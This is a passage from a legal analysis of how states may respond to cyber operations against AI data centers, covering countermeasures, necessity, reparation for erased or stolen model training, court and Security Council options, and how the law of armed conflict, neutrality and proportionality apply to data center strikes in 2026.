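State C has safer ways to assist. It can share intelligence, send engineers and join in retorsion. It can also support a lawful countermeasure that State B itself decides on. Canada's position suggests this, since Canada accepts assistance but leaves the decision to the injured state. State C could also place a cyber unit at State B's disposal. Under Article 6 of the articles on state responsibility, the unit's acts then count as State B's own if it actually works under State B's authority. Delerue observes that states have hardly discussed this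 option.

### Acting before the attacker is known

Countermeasures are of little use in the first hours, when engineers can see which machines are sending the commands but not who controls them. During that time, State B can plead necessity instead. This plea does not require an earlier wrongful act, so it can excuse an operation against a server in State D even if State D is innocent and the attacker is unknown. It applies only if State B has no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest.

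Japan's active cyber defense legislation, passed in May 2025, allows the police to enter a server being used in an attack and neutralize the threat. The Self-Defense Forces may do the same against especially sophisticated attacks from abroad. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, but if there is no time, the authorities report to it afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister.

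Japan may regard the mildest operations as lawful without any excuse, because it holds that an operation must cause a certain level of harm to breach sovereignty. The experts who advised the government before the legislation discussed necessity as a basis for other operations. But approval under Japanese law does not make an operation lawful internationally. Japanese law lets the police act to prevent serious harm to property, while the plea of necessity requires a threat to an essential interest of the state. A company's lost training time could meet the first test but not the second.

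In the worked case, suppose on the second day State B traces the outage to rented computers in State D but does not know who rented them. If the site only trains a commercial model, State B has no convincing plea of necessity and should ask State D to suspend the accounts. If patients are in danger because a hospital network also depends on the site, and State D's officials do not answer, State B could block the commands for as long as the danger lasts. It should leave the computers and other customers' files intact and tell State D what it has done.

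Once State B identifies State A, it can consider countermeasures against State A. For anything State B does to machines in State D, it still needs State D's consent, a breach by State D, or a valid plea of necessity.

### Making State A stop and restore what it can

Under Article 30 of the articles on state responsibility, a state that has committed a wrong must end it, if it is continuing, and offer guarantees against repetition where circumstances require them. These duties do not depend on countermeasures. In the outage case, State A must withdraw from the site's systems as well as let the machines restart. If State A corrupted files, State B should demand a list of every file it altered, because otherwise the company may never be sure it has found them all. As a useful guarantee against repetition, State A might identify any hidden means of access it left behind.

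State A must then make full reparation, beginning with restitution, which restores the situation that existed before the wrong. The International Law Commission's *Reparation for Injury* allows exceptions only when restitution is materially impossible or its burden is out of all proportion to its benefit.

Ordinary restitution does not fit the theft of model weights, even if the theft was a breach. The company still has its weights, so getting a copy back would give it nothing. State A could restore the company's exclusive possession only by deleting every copy. Nobody outside State A could check this, and contractors or allies might already have copies. State A's developers may also have used the weights to train another model or to learn how the company builds its systems, and deleting the copies would not undo either.

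State A could not refuse to delete the copies it holds just because deletion would be an incomplete remedy. A state must make restitution as far as possible, and legal or practical difficulty is no excuse. If State A had published the weights, deletion would achieve almost nothing, and State A would have to pay compensation instead.

Erasure can be easier to repair than theft. If State A copied the weights before erasing them, it can return the copy, and the company can resume training after checking the copy for tampering. State A then owes compensation only for the delay.

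### How to value lost training

Compensation covers any financial loss that State B can prove, including lost profits, but not remote damage or a penalty. If State A steals a model, compensation is based on the company's own proven loss, even if State A saved $2 billion by copying the model instead of developing one. That loss could be measured, for example, by the sales lost to a rival product based on the stolen weights, or by the fee that a willing buyer would have paid for a license.

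The *Corfu Channel* case is a good precedent for compensating destroyed equipment. The court awarded Britain £700,087 for the destroyer *Saumarez*, the cost of replacing the ship when it was lost. This suggests that compensation for 20,000 ruined chips should be their replacement price on the day of the attack, adjusted if the owner salvages parts.

Lost training has no market price, but the company can repeat the work. The estimate of $288 million to $564 million for the erasure, depending on chip rents, assumes that repeating the training takes the full 60 days. If better software has since cut that to 45 days, the lower figure falls to $216 million (45 days at $4.8 million a day).

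The company must not count the same loss twice. If it rents extra chips and releases the model on schedule, its main loss is the rent. If it repeats the training on its own chips and releases the model 60 days late, it may claim either the profits lost through the delay or the rent its chips could have earned in that time, but not both. Tribunals have been cautious about forecasts of future income because small changes in assumptions about prices or risk can greatly change the result. The company has much better evidence of future income from a product that already has paying customers than from an unfinished model.

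Book value is another common method, but it suits AI companies badly. A company that recorded its training costs as expenses may show almost no value for the model in its accounts. State A would have an incentive to propose this method.

State A could also seek a reduction if negligence contributed to the loss, for instance because the company kept no offline checkpoint. State B can also claim reasonable emergency costs, though not necessarily its officials' ordinary working time. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, which concerned the unlawful arrest of a ship, the tribunal rejected the flag state's claim for its officials' time because dealing with the arrest was part of the state's normal functions.

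Under the rules on diplomatic protection, State B can claim for the lost chip time only if the loss fell on a State B company, such as a local subsidiary. A foreign owner could therefore go without compensation because of how it arranged its companies, even if the attack plainly wronged State B.

### What courts and the Security Council can do

State B can sue State A at the International Court of Justice only if both states have consented, whether by special agreement, through a treaty clause or in a general declaration. Neither China nor the United States has a general declaration in force. The United States withdrew its declaration after the court accepted Nicaragua's case against it. State B should therefore search its treaties with State A for a clause that sends disputes to the court. Such a clause might cover only breaches of that treaty, so State B would have to connect the attack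 to a promise in the treaty, such as one to protect foreign investors.

The court has also rarely awarded compensation. *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (Paparinskis, 2024) notes that the court did so only once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*. It has done so in three cases since. The largest award came in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, out of more than $11 billion claimed. A full award for the erasure, at $288 million to $564 million, would be comparable in size.

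The International Law Commission is preparing more detailed rules on compensation. Oyarzabal (2026), a member, argued in July that the rules should take account of which obligation was broken, because generic rules would add little to the existing article. That approach could help with AI, since a method designed for oil spills is of little use for valuing a half-trained model.

Winning a case does not guarantee payment. If a state ignores a judgment, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which can decide on measures to enforce it. The United States refused to comply with the Nicaragua judgment, then vetoed a resolution calling on it to do so. Nicaragua later presented detailed arguments on compensation but dropped the case in 1991.

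State B can also take the attack itself to the Security Council. When the Council recommends ways of settling a dispute peacefully, the UN Charter requires the parties to abstain from voting, although members have often avoided applying this rule. The rule does not cover binding measures such as sanctions. If State A is China or the United States, it can therefore veto them, which leaves the Council mainly as a place for State B to present evidence and gather support. The General Assembly can discuss the matter without a veto, but it cannot order State A to pay.

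### What the company itself can claim

A company usually cannot bring an international claim against a foreign state unless a treaty allows it. An investment treaty between States B and C might allow the company to sue State B for failing to protect the site, but it would not give the company a claim against State A, where it has invested nothing.

State immunity is an obstacle to suing in national courts. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a man's suit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. American law lifts immunity for certain wrongful injuries only if the entire wrong took place in the United States, and this operation had begun abroad. Suits over most remote attacks on a data center would fail the same test. The British statute lifts immunity for damage to "tangible property", among other harms, if an act in the United Kingdom caused it. Tangible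 property includes chips but probably not model weights, so the statute may not cover an attack that only erases weights.

The company could sue a contractor or hosting firm that helped State A, if it can find one with assets. Insurance may be more useful. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that defense in 2023, and the parties settled. Insurers have tightened their terms, and since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some severe state-backed attacks.

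Some of these policies also give weight to a government's finding about who was responsible, so State B's public accusation could weaken the company's insurance claim. The company should check its policy before the announcement.

### A response to the 10-day outage

Suppose the company runs the site through a subsidiary incorporated in State B, so State B can claim for the $48 million of lost chip time. By the fourth day, State B has good evidence that State A's cyber command is causing the outage from a server in State A. State B accepts that a loss of functionality breaches sovereignty. No hospital or bank depends on the site.

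| State B's response | Cost to State A or its companies | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the cyber command out of the server until the outage ends | Small | Proportionate, reversible and aimed at stopping the wrong |
| Withhold $48 million it owes State A under an agreement, until State A pays compensation | $48 million, which State A can recover | Proportionate |
| Shut down a similar AI data center in State A | $4.8 million a day | Defensible only during the outage, if it puts pressure on State A's government and harms no public service |
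| Shut down ten such data centers for 30 days | 10 × 30 × $4.8 million = $1.44 billion | Excessive, at 30 times State B's loss |
| Erase 60 days of training in State A | $288 million | Excessive, and irreversible without a backup |

The first response is the best because it targets the people causing the outage. The third would cost State A's economy no more per day than State B is losing, but a private company would bear most of that cost, and the response might put little pressure on State A's government. The third response would also look like revenge if State B carried it out after the outage had ended.

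State B could send four notices:

1. **Day 4, demand.** "State B holds State A responsible for the continuing disruption of a data center on its territory, in breach of its sovereignty. State A must end the operation immediately, withdraw from the site's systems and compensate for the damage." State B attaches whatever evidence it can release.
2. **Day 5, notice of countermeasures.** "Unless the operation ends within 24 hours, State B will take temporary and proportionate countermeasures. It remains ready to negotiate at any time." State B does not have to name the server. If it has good reason to think that even this warning would let the cyber command move the operation elsewhere, it can rely on the exception for urgent measures, lock the operators out and send the notice immediately afterwards.
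3. **Day 11, claim for reparation.** The outage ended on the tenth day, perhaps because the operators had other machines. State B restores access to the server, claims $48 million with supporting records, and asks for a guarantee against repetition. It says that it will withhold the payment due under the agreement until the matter is settled, and proposes arbitration.
4. **On settlement, termination.** Once State A has made reparation, State B confirms in writing that its countermeasures are over and releases the money. If the two states go to arbitration instead, State B suspends the measure when the tribunal has been formed and can act. It may resume if State A then refuses to take part.

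## Apply the law of armed conflict if the states are at war

State A has almost no lawful way to destroy equipment at a data center in State B during peacetime. If the two states are at war, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) permits State A to attack the data center, provided it qualifies as a military target. A deliberate attack on a civilian site is a war crime.

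### When this law begins to apply

The law of armed conflict applies even if no state has declared war. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another. By that test, Iran started separate armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain when it bombarded them in 2026.

A cyber operation could probably start an armed conflict on its own. In Rule 82 of the Tallinn Manual, the experts agreed that hostilities may consist entirely of cyber operations, though they knew of no conflict that anyone had publicly described as beginning that way. They disagreed about how much damage a cyber operation must cause to start a conflict and whether Stuxnet had caused enough.

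In the worked case, ruining 20,000 chips is the variant most likely to start an armed conflict, although some experts would require more than one limited incident. Copying the weights would not start one. The other three variants are harder to classify because they cause no physical damage. State B should be careful about announcing that a conflict exists, because its own military computing would then be a lawful target. Whether a conflict exists depends on the facts, though, whatever either government calls the operation.

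The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, regardless of whether State A used force unlawfully or State B is acting in self-defense. If the rules protected only the side with the better cause, each government would claim to be that side and ignore the rules.

### The strikes of 2026

Nearly all the public practice on attacking data centers in war comes from physical strikes in 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS sites in the UAE. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that a nearby drone strike damaged its Bahrain site. Amazon's account does not show what Iran was aiming at. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on April 2 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the center in retaliation for the killing of Iranians.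 AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain that month, which took the whole region offline. In September it acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Data centers in Iran came under attack too. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5. On March 11, a missile destroyed a digital security center of the state-run Bank Sepah while the bank was processing military salaries, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). Another strike hit a data center at Sharif University that supports Iran's AI work, according to Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*.

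Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's data centers in the autumn. On September 23 a Russian attack damaged a data center in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* reports that Ukrainian drones struck five Russian sites between October 8 and 18. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's leading AI company. One belonged to the social media company VK, and another, still under construction, belonged to Sberbank. The first Yandex site, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers the company uses to develop its AI model, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). A regional governor quoted in the same report said the attacks had injured nine people.

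These strikes help show which targets are lawful in a cyber operation, because the test for a lawful target does not depend on the weapon. They offer no guidance on whether deleting files is an attack, because a drone that sets a building on fire is an attack under every definition. A closer precedent is from 2024, when Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data center affiliated with the Russian military, according to NDTV.

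### The test for a military objective

Any object that is not a military objective is a civilian object, and the parties may not attack it. Article 52(2) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition is also customary law, so it binds states outside the protocol, including the United States, Iran and Israel.

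Suppose State B's air force uses the site in the worked case to train a model that identifies targets. The site contributes to military action, and stopping it would hinder the air force. It is therefore a military objective, even though a private company owns it.

The answer is different if the site finished that work a year ago and has trained only commercial models since. The Intercept (2026) considers an Amazon site in Indiana that helped build Claude, the Anthropic model that reportedly helped speed up American airstrikes on Iran. Legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told the publication that the site could be a target if engineers there were currently training the model for military use. Just Security agrees that past training is not enough. This makes sense because destroying the site would not take the finished model away from the armed forces running it elsewhere. State A could still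 attack if it had good evidence that the air force would soon retrain the model there, since "purpose" covers intended future use.

Lawyers disagree most about a site that merely has a military customer. Just Security argues that a contract between a cloud company and an army does not matter in itself, because the particular building must serve the military or be certain to. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu reply that a contract for military use of a center's equipment can be enough evidence of the adversary's intent. They would also count some powerful computers as military objectives before any army has used them.

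The terms of the contract may matter more than this disagreement suggests. A contract that reserves 20,000 chips at the site for the air force from next month is strong evidence that the military will use that site, but one that lets the defense ministry buy computing anywhere in the company's network does not show which building the ministry will use. Treating powerful chips as targets because an army might want them goes too far, since almost every large AI data center would then qualify.

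If State A is unsure, the prevailing view is that it must treat the site as civilian. Iranian state television said the Guards struck Amazon's sites to identify their role in supporting enemy military activity, but an attacker must establish that role before striking. No public evidence shows that any army was using those sites. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. The more careful conclusion in Just Security is that they were unlawful if the sites had no current or nearly certain future military use.

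Ukraine may have had a better case for its strike at Sasovo, though for a reason unrelated to AI. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry, and it is unclear whether Ukraine meant to hit the plant or the data center, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, told Politico that storing military intelligence or powering military AI could make a data center a target. UA.News' summary of the Politico article, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*, adds that hosting propaganda accounts would not.

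Retaliation does not make a civilian site a lawful target. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the First Additional Protocol, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia called its strikes a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026), and President Zelensky described Ukraine's as "tit-for-tat", but neither phrase identifies a military use of the sites. Ukraine could lawfully attack a Yandex site that was serving the Russian army, whatever else Zelensky hoped to achieve, but it would need evidence of that site's military use.

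### Sites that serve both soldiers and civilians

Now suppose the air force uses 20,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, and the rest run models for businesses and hospitals. On the dominant view, the whole building is a military objective. Alcala and Nasu would examine the building, the servers and the data separately. Even on the dominant view, the rule of proportionality prohibits State A from attacking if it expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

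Governments disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of the building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel say it does not, at least where an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. Under this view, State A could ignore damage to the 80,000 civilian chips, worth 80,000 × $30,000 = $2.4 billion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes these rules, would count that damage if State A could identify the chips as purely civilian.

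Cyber operations weaken the American and Israeli position on its own terms. A missile may destroy every server in a hall, but an intruder might be able to disable only the air force's machines. The site is then no longer indivisible, and its civilian part is harder to ignore. Similarly, under Rule 112 of the Tallinn Manual, as Moffet and Travers describe it, a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center to damage the military servers inside would be indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused method.

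Losses outside the data center count toward proportionality if they are foreseeable and lead to death, injury or physical damage. Inconvenience, such as a late taxi, does not count, and lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of functionality does. *Data centre warfare* (DIESL, 2026) reports that outages after the Yandex strikes affected taxi apps, digital wallets and glucose monitors. An injury to a patient who relied on a monitor could count if the attacker should have expected it. Such harm may be hard to predict because cloud companies rarely disclose which services run in which building.

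Backups make the military advantage harder to assess. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying a server may offer no definite advantage if the army has the same information elsewhere. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) argues instead that the assessment must ignore backups. Just Security finds an advantage whether or not copies exist, but gives it less weight if they do. That approach suits AI well. Erasing one copy of a model's weights may achieve little because State B can back them up on a few drives, but State B cannot easily replace the computing power of 20,000 chips.

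### Whether the attacker must use a cyber operation instead

An attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. If disabling the air force's servers remotely would stop its work equally well, the ICRC's approach would require State A to do that instead of bombing the building. On the American and Israeli view, harm to the civilian servers may not be a reason to change methods, but danger to nearby homes and civilians inside the building still would be. The site's engineers generally remain civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

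*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a July 2026 report for UNIDIR by Biggio and Kastelic, reaches a similar result through Article 57(3) of the protocol. An attacker that can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If military data is itself an objective, State A may have to delete the data rather than attack the building.

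This duty applies only if the cyber operation is feasible. State A may have no access to the site, or it may need months to gain access when the air force is already using its model to direct strikes. The Jerusalem Post reports that an apparent cyberattack disrupted Bank Sepah's services the day before the missile struck. If those who launched the missile could have kept the payment system offline that way, they would have to explain why they needed to launch it. The public record does not show who carried out the cyberattack or whether they could have sustained it.

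State B must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from attacks, which could mean keeping military computing away from civilian servers. South Korea built a separate defense data center, and Amazon has made self-contained data centers for the Pentagon. If State B needs commercial chips, it could at least avoid sites that serve hospitals or banks. Klonowska and Schmitt note in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risks to civilians in war. Even if State B has chosen badly, State A must still observe proportionality and take precautions.

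### What counts as an attack

The full rules on proportionality and precautions apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), law professor Rain Liivoja orders the views on which cyber operations count as attacks from narrowest to broadest. The table applies these views to the erasure variant, assuming a wartime operation against a purely civilian site.

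| What makes a cyber operation an attack | Who holds this view | Is erasing 60 days of training an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because code alone is not violence | No state publicly | No |
| Expected death, injury or physical damage | All the Tallinn experts as a minimum; Israel | No |
| Damage, including a need to replace physical parts | Most Tallinn experts; Ukraine | No, because the drives still work |
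| A system stops functioning, even if nothing breaks | Some Tallinn experts; the ICRC; France | Arguable |
| Corruption or destruction of data | Germany and some other states | Yes |

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the term in their national positions. They place 12 in a broad camp, which does not require physical damage, and six in a narrow one. The other six have not taken a side. The narrow camp consists of Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel and New Zealand. Israel would still count a loss of functionality that is a step toward physical damage, for example when cutting the power to a military airfield makes an aircraft crash.

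States in the broad camp disagree with one another. France counts an operation as an attack if it stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly, so the 10-day outage would be an attack. The erasure is less clear under France's approach because the chips still work, and it is unclear under the sovereignty rule for the same reason. Germany's definition also covers harm to stored information, so it avoids that problem. Pakistan's definition focuses on data that critical infrastructure needs, so it would protect a hospital's model more clearly than an unfinished chatbot.

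The destruction variant counts as an attack under every view a state has published. Corruption could count as an attack immediately under the German approach, and under the French approach when the model stops working properly. Theft is not an attack, because copying weights harms neither the system nor the data.

### Whether data is an object

The rules protect civilian "objects", so it also matters whether the erased model weights and training data are objects. Only 11 states have addressed this, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Seven, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, say that data is an object. Denmark and Israel say it is not, because they take an object to be something people can see and touch. They would still treat deletion as an attack if it could foreseeably harm people or physical things. Two states are undecided.

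The ICRC warns that the law would leave a gap if data did not count as an object, because an army could wipe medical files, tax records or bank accounts without attacking any object. The Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* reports that Russian attackers have used more than 15 types of data-destroying malware during the war in Ukraine. But the ICRC's argument concerns essential civilian data, and a company's half-trained model is not obviously essential. Costa Rica's position is more useful to State B because it also mentions corporate data.

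Biggio and Kastelic apply the narrow and broad views to an operation similar to the erasure. Malware enters the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centers, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. The malware deletes data in both but breaks nothing. On the narrow views, this is not an attack, and commanders mainly have to take constant care to spare civilians. On the broad views, it is an attack, and it is indiscriminate if the malware spreads through civilian and military data alike.

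Their report is less clear about what the narrow views permit. It says that even operations that fall short of an attack may be directed only at military objectives, but concludes that this principle would not limit the malware. The first statement is closer to Article 48 of the protocol, which covers all military "operations". State B could therefore argue that State A may not target a civilian company's servers even if deleting their files is not an attack. State A would answer that it was targeting only the data, which it does not consider a civilian object.

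In the worked case, the German approach gives State B its best claim. It treats the 60 days of training as a civilian object and their deletion as an attack, which makes State A's operation unlawful whether the loss was $288 million or much less. France's view that data is an object also supports State B. Under Israel's position, the operation is not an attack, regardless of the loss.

The broad view also exposes data to lawful attack. If State B's air force is training a targeting model, the weights can themselves be a military objective, and State A may erase them subject to proportionality and precautions. Erasing them would usually be better for civilians than burning the building. The broad view is more convincing for data that civilians depend on, because losing the data can hurt them more than losing the drive that holds it. However, State B cannot present this view as settled customary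 law because so few governments have taken a public position.

### Data centers in neutral states

A state that stays out of a war is neutral, and the warring parties may not fight on its territory. Cloud computing makes this rule harder to apply, because an army can use chips in a country far from the fighting. An Israeli intelligence unit, for example, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. Storing those files on a company's servers there did not make the Netherlands a party to the war. But UNIDIR warns that when an army uses computers in another country, the army's enemy may feel compelled to strike there, spreading the war.

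The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war, the main treaty on the subject, makes neutral territory inviolable. A neutral state may still leave its telegraph and telephone lines open to the warring parties if it treats both sides alike, and it need not stop private companies from selling them weapons. Internet traffic is similar enough to a telephone call for the first exception to cover it. But a data center does more than carry messages, and it is unclear whether renting out chips to train a military model is more like selling supplies or hosting a military base.

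The Tallinn Manual adapts the law of neutrality to computer networks in Rules 150 to 153. Warring states may not direct cyber operations against computer infrastructure in neutral territory or launch them from there, and a neutral state must not knowingly allow them to be launched from its territory. If the neutral state fails to stop such an operation, the opposing state may take the steps necessary to counter it. The Manual limits this exception to serious violations that pose an immediate threat and leave no timely alternative.

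Suppose State B's air force moves its work to a rented data center in neutral State D. If it only trains a model there, State A has a weak case for attacking the site and should protest to State D. If the air force uses the servers to launch cyberattacks on State A, State D must stop them once it knows about them. State A could disable those servers if State D refused and the danger was immediate, but it should leave other customers' machines alone. A missile strike would be much harder to justify, and State A would also have to explain why it didn't violate the UN Charter's ban on force against State D.

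Even if State C is neutral, its company's ownership of a data center in State B does not protect the site. If State B's armed forces use the data center, State A may attack it under the same conditions as a locally owned site. State C would then be unlikely to obtain compensation, as the 1898 telegraph cable dispute shows.
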